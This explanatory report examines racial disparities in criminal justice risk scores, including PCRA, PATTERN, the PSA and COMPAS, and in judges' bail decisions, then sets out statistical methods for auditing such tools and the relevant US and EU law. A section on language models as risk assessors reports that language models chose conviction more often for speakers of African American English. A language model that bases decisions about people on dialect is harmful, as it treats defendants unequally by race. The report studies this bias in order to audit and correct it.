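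Patrol time is also not harmful in itself. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes the Pittsburgh experiment, which used forecasts of serious violence because reports of it depend less on where police already are. Akpinar and colleagues report that serious violence fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots and 24 percent in chronic ones, and that police made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols. A programme with the same patrol time and thousands of searches would impose a very different burden. An audit should therefore count stops and searches per resident by race, inside and outside flagged squares, and report how often searches find anything. If those rates differ by race, auditors should apply the threshold tests that researchers use on traffic stops, because average success rates can mislead.

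To measure accuracy, a department could leave a random sample of flagged squares without extra patrols and count the crimes that victims report there. If there were few, extra patrols could not be the reason, so the department could tell a bad forecast from successful deterrence. It could then compare the forecast with a simple list of the squares that had the most crime last year, separately for neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups. It could also send some patrols to randomly chosen unflagged squares to see what officers find there.

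All of this requires logs of where officers went, whom they stopped, and whether a forecast or a federal tip prompted each action. Officers in the Los Angeles trial used their in-car computers to record when they entered and left each square, so keeping patrol logs is feasible.

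## Findings on other risk tools and on human judges

In Broward County, the false positive rate of COMPAS was about twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, although a flag was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Official reviews of a federal prison tool found a gap of similar size, but that tool's scores also corresponded to different levels of risk in different groups. Whether a risk score makes decisions fairer also depends on how judges decide without one and how they respond to one.

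### The federal probation tool

Federal probation officers complete the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) when someone begins supervision in the community. It helps them decide how closely to supervise the person and which services to offer. Judges do not use it for sentencing. The PCRA has 15 items, which add up to a score from 0 to 18. Half of the available points come from criminal history, a category that includes age, and the rest come from education and employment, social networks, substance abuse and attitude.

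Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, tested whether a PCRA score means the same thing for Black and white people. Lowenkamp works for the federal courts' administrative office, which developed the tool, and also co-wrote the reply to ProPublica by Flores and colleagues. From 48,475 people assessed between 2010 and 2013, they matched each Black person with a white person of the same age, sex and type of offence. They followed the arrest records of the 33,074 matched people for at least a year, and almost three years on average.

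In the matched sample, 31 percent of Black people and 24 percent of white people had a new arrest, and 9 percent of Black people and 6 percent of white people had a new arrest for a violent crime. Within each risk category, the two groups' rates were much closer.

| Percent with a new arrest | Any offence, Black | Any offence, white | Violent offence, Black | Violent offence, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
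| Low | 12 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Low to moderate | 30 | 27 | 8 | 7 |
| Moderate | 49 | 48 | 16 | 14 |
| High | 62 | 66 | 23 | 19 |

Skeem and Lowenkamp then used the same kind of regression test that Flores and colleagues used for COMPAS. When the outcome was arrest for any type of offense, race did not significantly improve the prediction once the score was known, and an extra point raised the odds of arrest about equally for Black and white people. White people were arrested for violent offenses slightly less often than Black people with the same score, so the PCRA modestly overestimated white people's risk of such an arrest.

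Matching isolates the effect of race but makes the sample less like the population that officers score, in which Black people were on average younger and more often male. In the unmatched sample, white people had 19 percent lower odds of any new arrest than Black people with the same score, and 26 percent lower odds of a violent arrest. Both differences were statistically significant. In the population that officers score, the tool therefore underestimated Black people's risk of arrest relative to white people's, which is the opposite of the bias that critics of risk scores usually suspect.

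Black people still had higher scores on average, 7.4 points versus 6.2 in the matched sample and 7.7 versus 5.8 in the unmatched one. Criminal history accounted for 66 percent of the gap in the matched sample, and education and employment for another 28 percent. Substance abuse, social networks and attitude contributed almost nothing. Within criminal history, the number of prior arrests mattered most.

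The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has argued that criminal history has become a proxy for race. Skeem and Lowenkamp reject this. By their definition, criminal history would be a proxy only if race were the stronger predictor and criminal history added nothing to it. In their data, criminal history predicted violent arrest much better than race did and accounted for 76 percent of the association between race and violent arrest, so it does not meet that definition. But their figures support a more practical worry, which they share, that an agency that gives criminal history more weight is likely to widen the racial gap in scores.

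They also deny that the PCRA merely uses biased records to predict biased arrests. They found that its other items helped predict violent arrest even after controlling for criminal history, and similar tools predict offences that people admit to in interviews. This is good evidence that the scores carry information about conduct, but it doesn't show that police record conduct equally well in both groups.

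Skeem and Lowenkamp published no false positive or false negative rates. Black people had the higher base rate, and a given score meant roughly the same for both groups, so Black people would probably have had the higher false positive rate at any threshold, as in Broward.

### PATTERN and its official reviews

The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to assess the risk of everyone in federal prison and to review its tool every year, including for racial neutrality. The department's tool is PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. It has separate scales for men and women, and for any reoffending and violent reoffending. "Any reoffending" means that, within three years, a person is arrested again, other than for most traffic offences, or returns to federal prison.

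The PATTERN score affects how long people stay in prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of programmes they complete. Those rated minimum or low risk on both scales can earn five more days. A false positive here is someone who could have gone home earlier and would not have been arrested.

The Bureau of Prisons began using the tool in January 2020, after its developers had removed two items thought to widen racial disparities, age at first arrest and voluntary surrender. Outside consultants then found errors in its data and code. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), correcting the errors changed 37 of 60 item weights and would have moved about one in ten prisoners to a different risk level. A separate check found that for more than 20 percent of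 prisoners, the level staff calculated by hand did not match the computer's. The consultants rebuilt the tool, and the Justice Department adopted the new version in April 2022.

The consultants had found racial differences in the earlier version too, and the rebuild did not remove them. The table shows how much more or less often members of each group reoffended than white people of the same sex with the same score. A minus sign means that PATTERN overestimated the group's risk relative to white people's.

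| Difference in percentage points, by year of release | 2014–15 | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men, any reoffending | −0.5 | −2.1 | −3.0 | −6.6 |
| Hispanic men, any reoffending | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −4.3 |
| Native American men, any reoffending | +13.7 | +15.3 | +14.1 | +12.5 |
| Black women, any reoffending | −5.8 | −7.1 | −6.4 | −7.9 |
| Black men, violent reoffending | +5.0 | +4.3 | +4.7 | +4.9 |

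All of these differences are statistically significant except the first. PATTERN also overestimated Asian men's risk of any reoffending, by 7 to 9 points.

Missing records may explain part of the result for Native Americans. Until recently, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest information to the national system, so some people's criminal histories may look shorter than they are. The overestimate for Black men grew over time, and the reviewers suggest that changing arrest rates may have contributed. If police arrested Black men less readily after their release than before, their old records would overpredict their later arrests. Such a trend cannot fully explain the overestimate for Black women, because the developers' own data already showed it.

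In April 2022 the Attorney General also raised the minimum score for a medium-risk rating on the general scales (from 35 to 39 for women). This made more people eligible for the extra credits and narrowed most of the racial gaps in eligibility. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) quotes the department's acknowledgement that the change "will not directly correct" the unequal predictions. Wherever the threshold is set, a Black woman and a white woman with the same score still have different chances of reoffending.

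The newest available review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. Its published counts give these reoffending rates for men at each risk level.

| Percent of men who reoffended within three years | Any, Black | Any, white | Violent, Black | Violent, white |
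|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 7 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 30 | 32 | 12 | 9 |
| Medium | 55 | 63 | 24 | 19 |
| High | 76 | 80 | 43 | 32 |

At every risk level, Black men reoffended less often than white men when rated on the general scale, but more often when rated on the violence scale. The largest difference in reoffending between groups with the same rating involved Native American men, 56 percent of whom reoffended after being rated low risk on the general scale.

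If medium and high ratings count as flags, PATTERN's general scale wrongly flagged 41 percent of the Black men and 19 percent of the white men who did not reoffend, about the same ratio as in Broward. Unlike in Broward, flagged Black men were also less likely to reoffend than flagged white men (66 percent compared with 72 percent). Gaebler and Goel's test for unequal thresholds, which was inconclusive for COMPAS, indicates that PATTERN flagged Black men at a lower level of actual risk than white men, provided that risk is distributed as the test assumes. The test gives this result because PATTERN flagged white men less often (38 percent, compared with 59 percent of Black men) and the white men it flagged reoffended more often.

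The figures for women are further evidence of a fault that base rates cannot explain. Among Black women, 27 percent reoffended, compared with 34 percent of white women, so a calibrated score should normally have given Black women the lower false positive rate. Instead, their rate was 13 percent, while the rate for white women was 11 percent. The two-point gap could be chance, but Black women still did not have the lower rate that would be expected.

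Error rates can be misleading on their own. The violence scale for men underestimated Black men's risk of a recorded violent arrest, yet among men who had no violent arrest, it wrongly flagged 47 percent of Black men and 29 percent of white men. Those error rates alone could lead an auditor to conclude that the scale exaggerated Black men's risk.

The National Institute of Justice calls the unequal predictions its leading concern about PATTERN. One possible remedy is to predict new convictions instead of arrests. In September 2023, the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to assemble the necessary data, but the 2024 review gives no date for it. All the reviews so far applied the score to people who left prison before the tool came into use, so they cannot show whether the credits, or officials' knowledge of the scores, changed what people did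 after release.

### The Public Safety Assessment

Studies of the PSA, the pretrial tool with the public formula, found smaller or more limited differences by race. *Public safety assessment* (2020) examined 164,597 cases in Kentucky. It found that the score for missing court predicted missed court dates differently for Black and white defendants, but concluded that this difference did not lead to disparate impact. It found no significant racial difference in how the tool predicted new arrests or new violent arrests.

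Severson and Ferguson, in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County’s Public Safety Assessment*, examined 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico from 2017 to 2023. When comparing a defendant who had a given outcome, such as a missed court date, with one who did not, the tool ranked the first as higher risk 58 to 69 percent of the time, depending on the outcome. It performed similarly across racial groups for missed court dates and new arrests, but its violence flag performed poorly for Black defendants. Black people are a small minority in the county, so that finding may be based on few violent arrests.

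The table brings together the comparisons between Black and white people. PATTERN's figures are for people released in 2019.

| Tool and outcome | Base rate, Black / white | Outcomes among Black people, compared with white people who have the same score | False positive rate, Black / white | False negative rate, Black / white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCRA, any arrest | 31% / 24% | About the same | | |
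| PCRA, violent arrest | 9% / 6% | Slightly more | | |
| PATTERN, men, any reoffending | 50% / 43% | Fewer, by 7 points | 41% / 19% | 23% / 37% |
| PATTERN, men, violent | 25% / 13% | More, by 5 points | 47% / 29% | 19% / 28% |
| PATTERN, women, any reoffending | 27% / 34% | Fewer, by 8 points | 13% / 11% | 57% / 64% |
| PATTERN, women, violent | 7% / 4% | More, by 2 points | 9% / 5% | 56% / 87% |
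| PSA in Kentucky, missed court | | Relationship differs by race | | |
| PSA in Kentucky, new arrest | | No significant difference | | |

The row for violence among women is the least certain, because only 285 women of any race had a violent arrest.

### How judges decide without a score

Human decisions have error rates too, but these rates are harder to measure because judges rarely write down a probability, and nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

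Arnold, Dobbie and Hull addressed the second problem in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022). They used about 595,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, in which the courts had assigned judges almost at random. This let them estimate the average risk of misconduct among all Black and all white defendants, including those judges had detained. Judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants, and about two thirds of the gap remained when the researchers compared defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

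This measure is close to error rate balance applied to judges instead of software, so it can show a gap even if judges use one threshold for everyone. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull fitted another model to separate the causes of such a gap. They found evidence that judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard and that judges used race, or facts associated with it, to assess risk.

Their result makes it hard to defend judges' unaided decisions as a neutral baseline. It does not show that a risk score would do better, because that depends on the score and on how judges respond to it.

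### What judges do with a score

The best-known evidence from practice comes from Kentucky. A 2011 law there required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason.

Megan Stevenson evaluated the law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than one million cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. After accounting for regional trends within the state, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

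Alex Albright studied the same law in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* and found that it widened the racial gap in initial bail decisions. Judges overrode the default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in places with more white defendants also changed their decisions more after the law. The two studies are compatible because Albright looked at the first bail decision, while Stevenson looked at who stayed in jail, which also depends on later hearings and on whether defendants can pay bail.

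Even when a risk score is fair, judges can produce unequal error rates by overriding it more often for one group. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants all have a score that correctly gives each a 30 percent chance of a new arrest, and the default is release. For reasons unrelated to risk, judges override the default and detain 20 of the white defendants and 40 of the Black defendants. In each group, 70 people would have had no new arrest if released. Judges detain about 14 of those 70 in the white group and 28 in the Black group, so the false positive rates are about 20 and 40 percent.

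The same thing can happen when every judge treats both groups alike. Suppose judges in one county release 90 percent of moderate-risk defendants and judges in another release 50 percent. If 80 of the 100 white defendants are in the first county and 80 of the 100 Black defendants are in the second, courts release 82 white defendants and 58 Black ones. An audit of the score would find nothing wrong in either example.

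Experiments avoid having to separate the effects of a new law from those of other changes at the time. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers chose at random whether the judge received the PSA in each case. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reported preliminary results from about 1,900 cases. The PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions and little effect on existing racial differences. The result may not apply where judges trust the score more or less than this judge did.

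Judges may also interpret the same score differently for different people. In a 2020 study, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan asked 340 judges to sentence a hypothetical defendant, varying whether the defendant was relatively poor and whether the file included a risk assessment. With the assessment, the share of judges who chose incarceration fell from about 60 to 44 percent for the better-off defendant and rose from about 46 to 61 percent for the poorer one. The experiment varied wealth, not race, and the judges' decisions had no real consequences, but it shows that the same risk information can make incarceration more likely for one defendant and less likely for another.

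### Language models as risk assessors

In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues also used the Dane County data to compare the judge's cash bail decisions with those that the PSA or a large language model would have made alone. Giving the judge the PSA did not make the decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with either the PSA or the language model made them worse. That language model is far behind current ones, so the result is weak evidence about what a 2026 model could do with the same files.

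Better predictions would not show whether a language model treats groups alike. The PCRA and PATTERN use fixed items and published weights, whereas a language model can respond to anything in a case file, including how a person writes or speaks. *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving several models statements by hypothetical defendants, some in African American English and some in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models chose conviction for 69 percent of the speakers of African American English and 62 percent of the others. Those models are old, and the task was to judge guilt rather than predict rearrest. The method would still work for a current model. An auditor can change only the dialect, name or neighbourhood in a file and check whether the score changes.

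## How to audit a risk score for racial disparities

Error rates alone can mislead an auditor, as the results for PATTERN's violence scale illustrate, so an audit needs several measurements. The auditor should write down early choices, such as whom to include and what counts as reoffending, before looking at the outcomes, because these choices can determine the result.

### Fix the decision and the people scored

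The auditor first names the decision, such as whether a judge releases a defendant at the first hearing, and the threshold that officials use for it. Error rates at any other threshold would not reflect how officials use the score. The population should be everyone the agency scored in a given period with the current version of the tool, including people the judge detained and people for whom the judge ignored the score.

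Audits often go wrong because the auditor uses whatever file is available. The official reviewers of PATTERN, for example, used data on people released before the tool came into use. Plotting the dates on which people received their scores can reveal processing errors like ProPublica's.

The auditor also has to find out who recorded each person's race and how, including whether the files count Hispanic people as white. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) lists doubts about the race entries among the criticisms of the COMPAS data.

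### Choose more than one outcome

No record measures offending directly. Fogliato and colleagues point out that reconviction and reincarceration are proxies for it, just as rearrest is. Counting convictions instead of arrests excludes some mistaken arrests, but convictions also depend on prosecutors, plea bargains and the quality of the defence.

The auditor should report several outcomes, and above all separate violence that victims report from offences that police find by looking, such as drug possession. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups are arrested for violence after a victim's report, and police also arrest 60 per 1,000 in group A and 180 per 1,000 in group B for drugs. If nobody is arrested for both, the base rate for "any new arrest" is 12 percent in group A and 24 percent in group B. A tool that predicts this outcome accurately would give group B twice the average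 risk of group A, although the two groups are equally violent as far as victims' reports show.

If police files name suspects, the auditor can also count cases in which a victim identified the person but police made no arrest. This captures some of the reoffending that arrest records miss, but it also includes mistaken accusations.

The most common mistake is to report only "any new arrest", which groups robbery with driving on an expired licence. Even the direction of a bias can depend on which outcome is measured, as it did for Black men with PATTERN.

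### Allow for outcomes that nobody could observe

A defendant in jail cannot be arrested for a new offence outside it, so the records never show whether detention was necessary. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain this problem, known as *selective labels*, because judges' earlier decisions hide the outcomes that a pretrial tool is supposed to predict.

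Suppose a court scores 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, A and B, and flags 400 in each. If the court released everyone, 200 of the flagged defendants and 120 of the others in each group would be arrested again, so the tool's error rates would be the same for both groups. But judges detain 100 randomly chosen flagged defendants in group A and 300 in group B, and release everyone else.

| | Either group, if all were released | Group A, as observed | Group B, as observed |
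|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| False positive rate | 29% | 24% | 9% |
| False negative rate | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Judges needlessly detained 150 people in group B and 50 in group A. Yet group B has the lower measured false positive rate, because the calculation leaves those people out. The positive predictive value is correct only because the judges randomly picked which flagged people to detain. If they had detained the most dangerous ones, the measured value would also be too low. The missing outcomes do not affect the share of each group that the tool flags, since calculating it requires no outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes.

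The most cautious remedy is to calculate *bounds* on the false positive rate. If all 300 detained people in group B would have been rearrested, the rate is 9 percent. If none would have, it is 42 percent (350 of 830). For group A, the range is 24 to 34 percent. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the data alone which group has the higher rate. Under the mild assumption that detained people would have been rearrested at least as often as released people with the same flag, the true rate is at most 29 percent in both groups.

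Another remedy is to train a second model on released people and use it to fill in the missing outcomes. That works if detained people resemble released people with the same recorded facts, but a judge may have detained someone because of a threat that isn't in the file. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail even if the data include everything the judge knew. One reason is that these corrections give extra weight to released people who resemble the detained ones, and there are no such people if judges detain everyone with a certain kind of record.

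De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some of these gaps with the experts' own decisions when experts consistently agree. This is risky in a racial audit because judges who agree may share the same bias.

Comparing lenient and strict judges gives better evidence when a court assigns cases at random. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 132 are rearrested, and the lenient judge releases 900, of whom 252 are rearrested. The lenient judge released 300 more people and had 120 more rearrests, so about 40 percent of the defendants whom only the strict judge would detain are rearrested when released.

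That estimate assumes that the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released. Random assignment alone is enough to give a range for the base rate. The lenient judge's cases have 100 missing outcomes, so between 252 and 352 of the 1,000 defendants would have had a new arrest if all had been released. An auditor would repeat the calculation by race and by score, which requires many cases, as in Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's study of New York City. The method fails if the assignment isn't random, for instance if one judge handles most of the weekend arrests.

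### Report rates, scores and numbers of people

The auditor can now publish results for each group at the thresholds in use. These should include the base rate, both error rates, the positive predictive value and the share flagged, along with the rate of each outcome at every score. The auditor has to check calibration score by score, because miscalibration at different scores on the same side of a threshold can cancel out in the results for that threshold.

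Many validation studies report mainly how often the tool ranks a person with the outcome above a person without it. That figure can be the same in two groups even if a score of 6 means a 30 percent risk in one and 50 percent in the other.

Publishing the counts behind error rates shows how many people the errors affected and lets readers calculate rates with different denominators. In Broward's published tables, COMPAS wrongly flagged 218 of every 1,000 Black defendants scored and 142 of every 1,000 white defendants. Per 1,000 scored in each group, it failed to flag 144 Black defendants and 188 white defendants who had a new arrest. The gap in wrong flags is 8 percentage points among everyone scored and 21 points among people without a new arrest.

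Auditors who focus on people wrongly flagged as high risk can overlook unequal treatment of people who do reoffend. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* recommends checking whether the tool flags some groups of reoffenders more often than others, which might reveal groups that the authorities prosecute too heavily. It also recommends checking the people rated low risk, since one group's low scores may be less reliable than another's.

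### Find out how much of the gap was avoidable

When base rates differ, some gap in error rates is expected, so the auditor needs a benchmark for the measured gap. Replacing one group's base rate with the other's in Chouldechova's formula gives only a rough benchmark, because the result depends on which other quantities the auditor holds fixed.

A more direct approach is to compare the score with other models that predict about as well. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) presents a method that searches these models for the smallest and largest racial disparities. In the Broward data, the method found that COMPAS had larger disparities than any comparably accurate model, but that all of these models still had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The county could therefore have narrowed the gap without losing accuracy, but probably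 could not have closed it.

This is stronger evidence of a fault in COMPAS than the few points that remain after adjusting for base rates. The comparison is still a demanding standard, because the competing models were trained on Broward's own records, while Northpointe developed COMPAS for other populations. The competing models also predicted the same recorded arrests, so the comparison can't reveal label bias.

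The auditor needs data on individuals for this comparison, but not the vendor's secret formula. The usual mistake is to stop after concluding either that any gap proves bias or that unequal base rates justify the whole gap.

### Test the result against flawed records

The auditor then estimates how much label bias would overturn each finding, using the sensitivity analysis that Fogliato and colleagues applied to COMPAS. The report should state the result so that readers can compare it with other evidence, such as "this conclusion fails if 4 percent of white defendants reoffended without being caught". The auditor should also test errors in both directions.

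Selective labels and label bias can occur together, and an auditor who treats them separately may understate the uncertainty. In the example of the two judges, the 252 rearrests among people the lenient judge released don't include people who reoffended but weren't arrested. A range that accounts for the 100 detained people but not for these uncaught reoffenders is correct for an audit of arrests but too narrow for an audit of offending.

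### Compare with decisions made without the tool

A tool with unequal error rates may still improve on what came before. To find out, the auditor should compare the decisions officials make with and without the score, rather than the scores themselves. The best design is to choose at random which cases come with a score, as researchers did in Dane County. If that is impossible, the auditor can compare courts that adopted the tool with similar courts that had not yet adopted it.

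A fair comparison requires similar detention rates before and after the score was introduced. If judges used to detain 30 percent of defendants and now detain 20 percent, false positive rates will probably fall in both groups even if the score carries no information. The auditor can correct for this by asking whom the judges would have detained under the old practice if limited to 20 percent, but that requires estimating how they ranked defendants.

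A simple before-and-after comparison is the weakest design, because arrest rates, judges and laws also change. An auditor who relies on one should at least check whether courts without the tool changed in the same way. Auditors also need records of overrides in any design, because a disparity may come from how judges use the score rather than from the formula.

### Follow up the people flagged

A false positive can mean an extra phone call each week or a month in jail. Suppose a court wrongly flags 100 people in group A and 60 in group B, and both groups have the same number of people without a new arrest. Group A has the higher false positive rate. But if the wrongly flagged people in group A spend an average of 3 days in jail, and those in group B spend an average of 20 because fewer of them can pay bail, group B spends 1,200 days in needless detention and group A only 300.

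For each group, the auditor should record days in jail, conditions of release, services offered and received, and new arrests for breaking the conditions. Conditions matter for accuracy as well as fairness, because someone who has to report weekly and take drug tests has more ways to fail than someone released without conditions. Close supervision can therefore make a wrong flag look correct. The auditor can report new offences separately from breaches of supervision to show where this may have happened.

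Auditors can also ask who else saw the scores, because an audit of only the original purpose would miss other uses, such as Chicago officers' reported searches of the Strategic Subjects List for suspects.

### Allow for small numbers

The sample behind an error rate is often much smaller than the number of people scored. A false positive rate, for example, uses only people without the predicted outcome, such as a new arrest. Suppose that rate is 30 percent in one group and 20 percent in another. If each group has 200 people without a new arrest, a 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 18 points. With 50 such people in each group, it runs from about -7 to 27 points. A small county that finds "no significant difference" may have too few cases to detect one, so the auditor should publish the interval.

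Auditors need to check combinations of race, sex and age, because a tool can work well for Black defendants on average and badly for Black women. But splitting a file by three races, two sexes and three age bands gives 18 groups, some of them tiny. Testing every group also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of the 18 tests has a 5 percent chance of finding a gap that doesn't exist, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 60 percent.

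An auditor who runs many tests can require stronger evidence, but will then miss more real problems. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) measured this trade-off in simulations of 26 small groups. When every group's gap was exactly at the permitted limit, the strict test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5 percent of runs, and the most sensitive test did so in 90 percent. When every group's gap exceeded the limit by a quarter of a standard deviation, the strict test found 29 percent of the violations and the most sensitive test found 59 percent. Tang and colleagues recommend the strict test for formal findings and the more sensitive ones for early warnings.

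### Set a tolerance before seeing the results

With enough data, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Tang and colleagues therefore test whether a gap is larger than a *tolerance*, the largest gap that the auditor has decided in advance to accept. Their strict test works in three steps:

1. The auditor chooses the measure, the direction of gap that would count against the tool, and the tolerance.
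2. For each possible size of gap, the method calculates how well the data fit it. It does this by finding the smallest change in the weight given to each record that would produce a gap of exactly that size.
3. The method compares the best fit within the tolerance with the best fit for a gap of any size in the chosen direction. If the first is much worse, the auditor declares a violation.

The test also gives a lower bound for the gap. If the bound is above the tolerance, the test certifies a violation. If it is above zero but within the tolerance, there is evidence of a gap but not of an unacceptable one.

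Tang and colleagues applied the test to the positive predictive value of COMPAS in Broward, which was 3.8 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants in the published tables. The lower bound on this difference was 2.51 points at 90 percent confidence. COMPAS fails the test if the tolerance is 1 point, but the test does not establish a violation if the tolerance is 3 points. An agency could therefore get either result by setting its tolerance after seeing the bound.

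The bound is less certain than it looks because the calculation treats the white figure as exact, though it is an estimate from only 854 flagged white defendants, compared with 2,174 flagged Black defendants. A standard calculation that allows for error in both figures gives a lower bound of about 1.3 points at 90 percent confidence and 0.6 points at 95 percent. COMPAS would then fail the 1-point test at 90 percent confidence but not at 95 percent.

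Data quality matters even more. The example uses the file with ProPublica's processing error. In Barenstein's corrected data, the gap is about 6 points, and the method that gave a bound of 2.51 would give one above 4, so COMPAS would fail the 3-point test too.

The choice of measure can also matter more than the choice of tolerance. If the auditor tested the false positive rate instead, the 21-point gap would exceed any tolerance up to about 18 points.

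Tang and colleagues also compared rates of new arrests in smaller groups of flagged defendants. Among those flagged, the rate for Black men under 25 was at least 8 percentage points higher than for white defendants overall, and the rate for white women under 25 was at least 15 points lower than the average. These differences are larger than the one between Black and white defendants, and an audit by race alone would miss them. However, the researchers did not adjust the bounds for the number of groups tested, and one group, white women over 45, had only 27 members.

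The tolerance cannot be derived from statistics, so someone accountable to the public should set it. It should be smaller when a flag leads to jail than when it leads to an offer of help.

### When the tool has the wrong aim

A tool that an agency should not use can still pass all these tests. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, illustrate this with an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted future costs. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with similar illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Predicting something closer to medical need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

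Ragnedda and Ruiu warn of "bias laundering", in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target and then gains authority from a favourable audit. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem and what the alternatives were, who controls the system, who benefits from it and who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. They also want public contracts to guarantee access to documentation, change logs and independent testing. Those guarantees would have helped auditors examine a secret formula like that of COMPAS.

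The objection holds for audits that check scores only against the outcome the tool was built to predict. In the health example, though, researchers found the fault by comparing patients' scores with a second outcome, their actual health. A criminal justice auditor who reports several outcomes has the same chance to notice that a tool predicts policing rather than crime.

The choice of which outcome to predict can't settle whether the decision is justified. A tool might predict missed court dates equally well for every group, and a judge might still use it to jail people who needed only a text message reminder. An auditor can describe that alternative and estimate its effects, but is poorly placed to decide how much risk a community should accept. The four questions have no pass mark, so they can't replace the measurements. They are most useful before an agency buys a tool, while the agency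 can still choose a different response.

### Legal duties in the United States

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which include many police departments and courts. For decades, Justice Department regulations also barred recipients from using methods that had a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. The Department of Justice (2025) removed those provisions on 10 December 2025 and said that it would no longer pursue recipients for disparate impact under Title VI.

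The change follows Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The department argued that the old rules pushed agencies to take race into account and burdened them with the cost of impact analyses. Defendants cannot enforce the old standard themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs had no right to sue under those regulations. The U.S. Department of Transportation has made the same change to its rules.

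None of this forbids an audit, but it removes one of the main federal reasons to do one. An agency that finds a large avoidable gap also has less legal pressure to fix it.

Some specific duties remain, such as the annual review of PATTERN under the First Step Act. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. The memorandum covers the agencies' own systems, not those of county courts or city police.

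State law matters more for most risk scores. California's SB 36, passed in 2019, requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years, which includes measuring any disparate effect by race, ethnicity or gender. An Idaho law from the same year lets the public inspect the records used to build and validate pretrial tools, which makes the tools easier for outsiders to audit.

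### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act bans one kind of crime prediction and regulates others. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that this ban is narrow. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity, or location-based forecasts that do not profile anyone.

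Most reoffending scores therefore remain legal but count as "high-risk", which brings its own duties. The examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, an official guide, include scores used by criminal courts, probation officers, prisons, and police processing young suspects. The guide excludes forecasts of where burglaries are likely, so the Act's high-risk duties would not require an audit of a system like PredPol.

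The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting individual crime solely from profiling or personality | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk duties for reoffending scores | 2 December 2027 |
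| Deadline for systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to look for, prevent and correct biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Public bodies that use these systems will have to identify the groups affected, assess the risks to their rights and arrange for redress. But the provider of a reoffending score checks its own compliance, and the Act does not specify which error rates to compare or how large a gap is acceptable. Bodies that enforce equality law can provide outside scrutiny, and may obtain documents through the national regulator.

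The 2026 regulation also makes audits easier. European data protection law restricts the use of data on race, which auditors need to compare error rates across racial groups. Agencies that use high-risk systems may now process this data when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, subject to safeguards such as deleting it afterwards. Under the regulation, this permission does not require them to look for bias.

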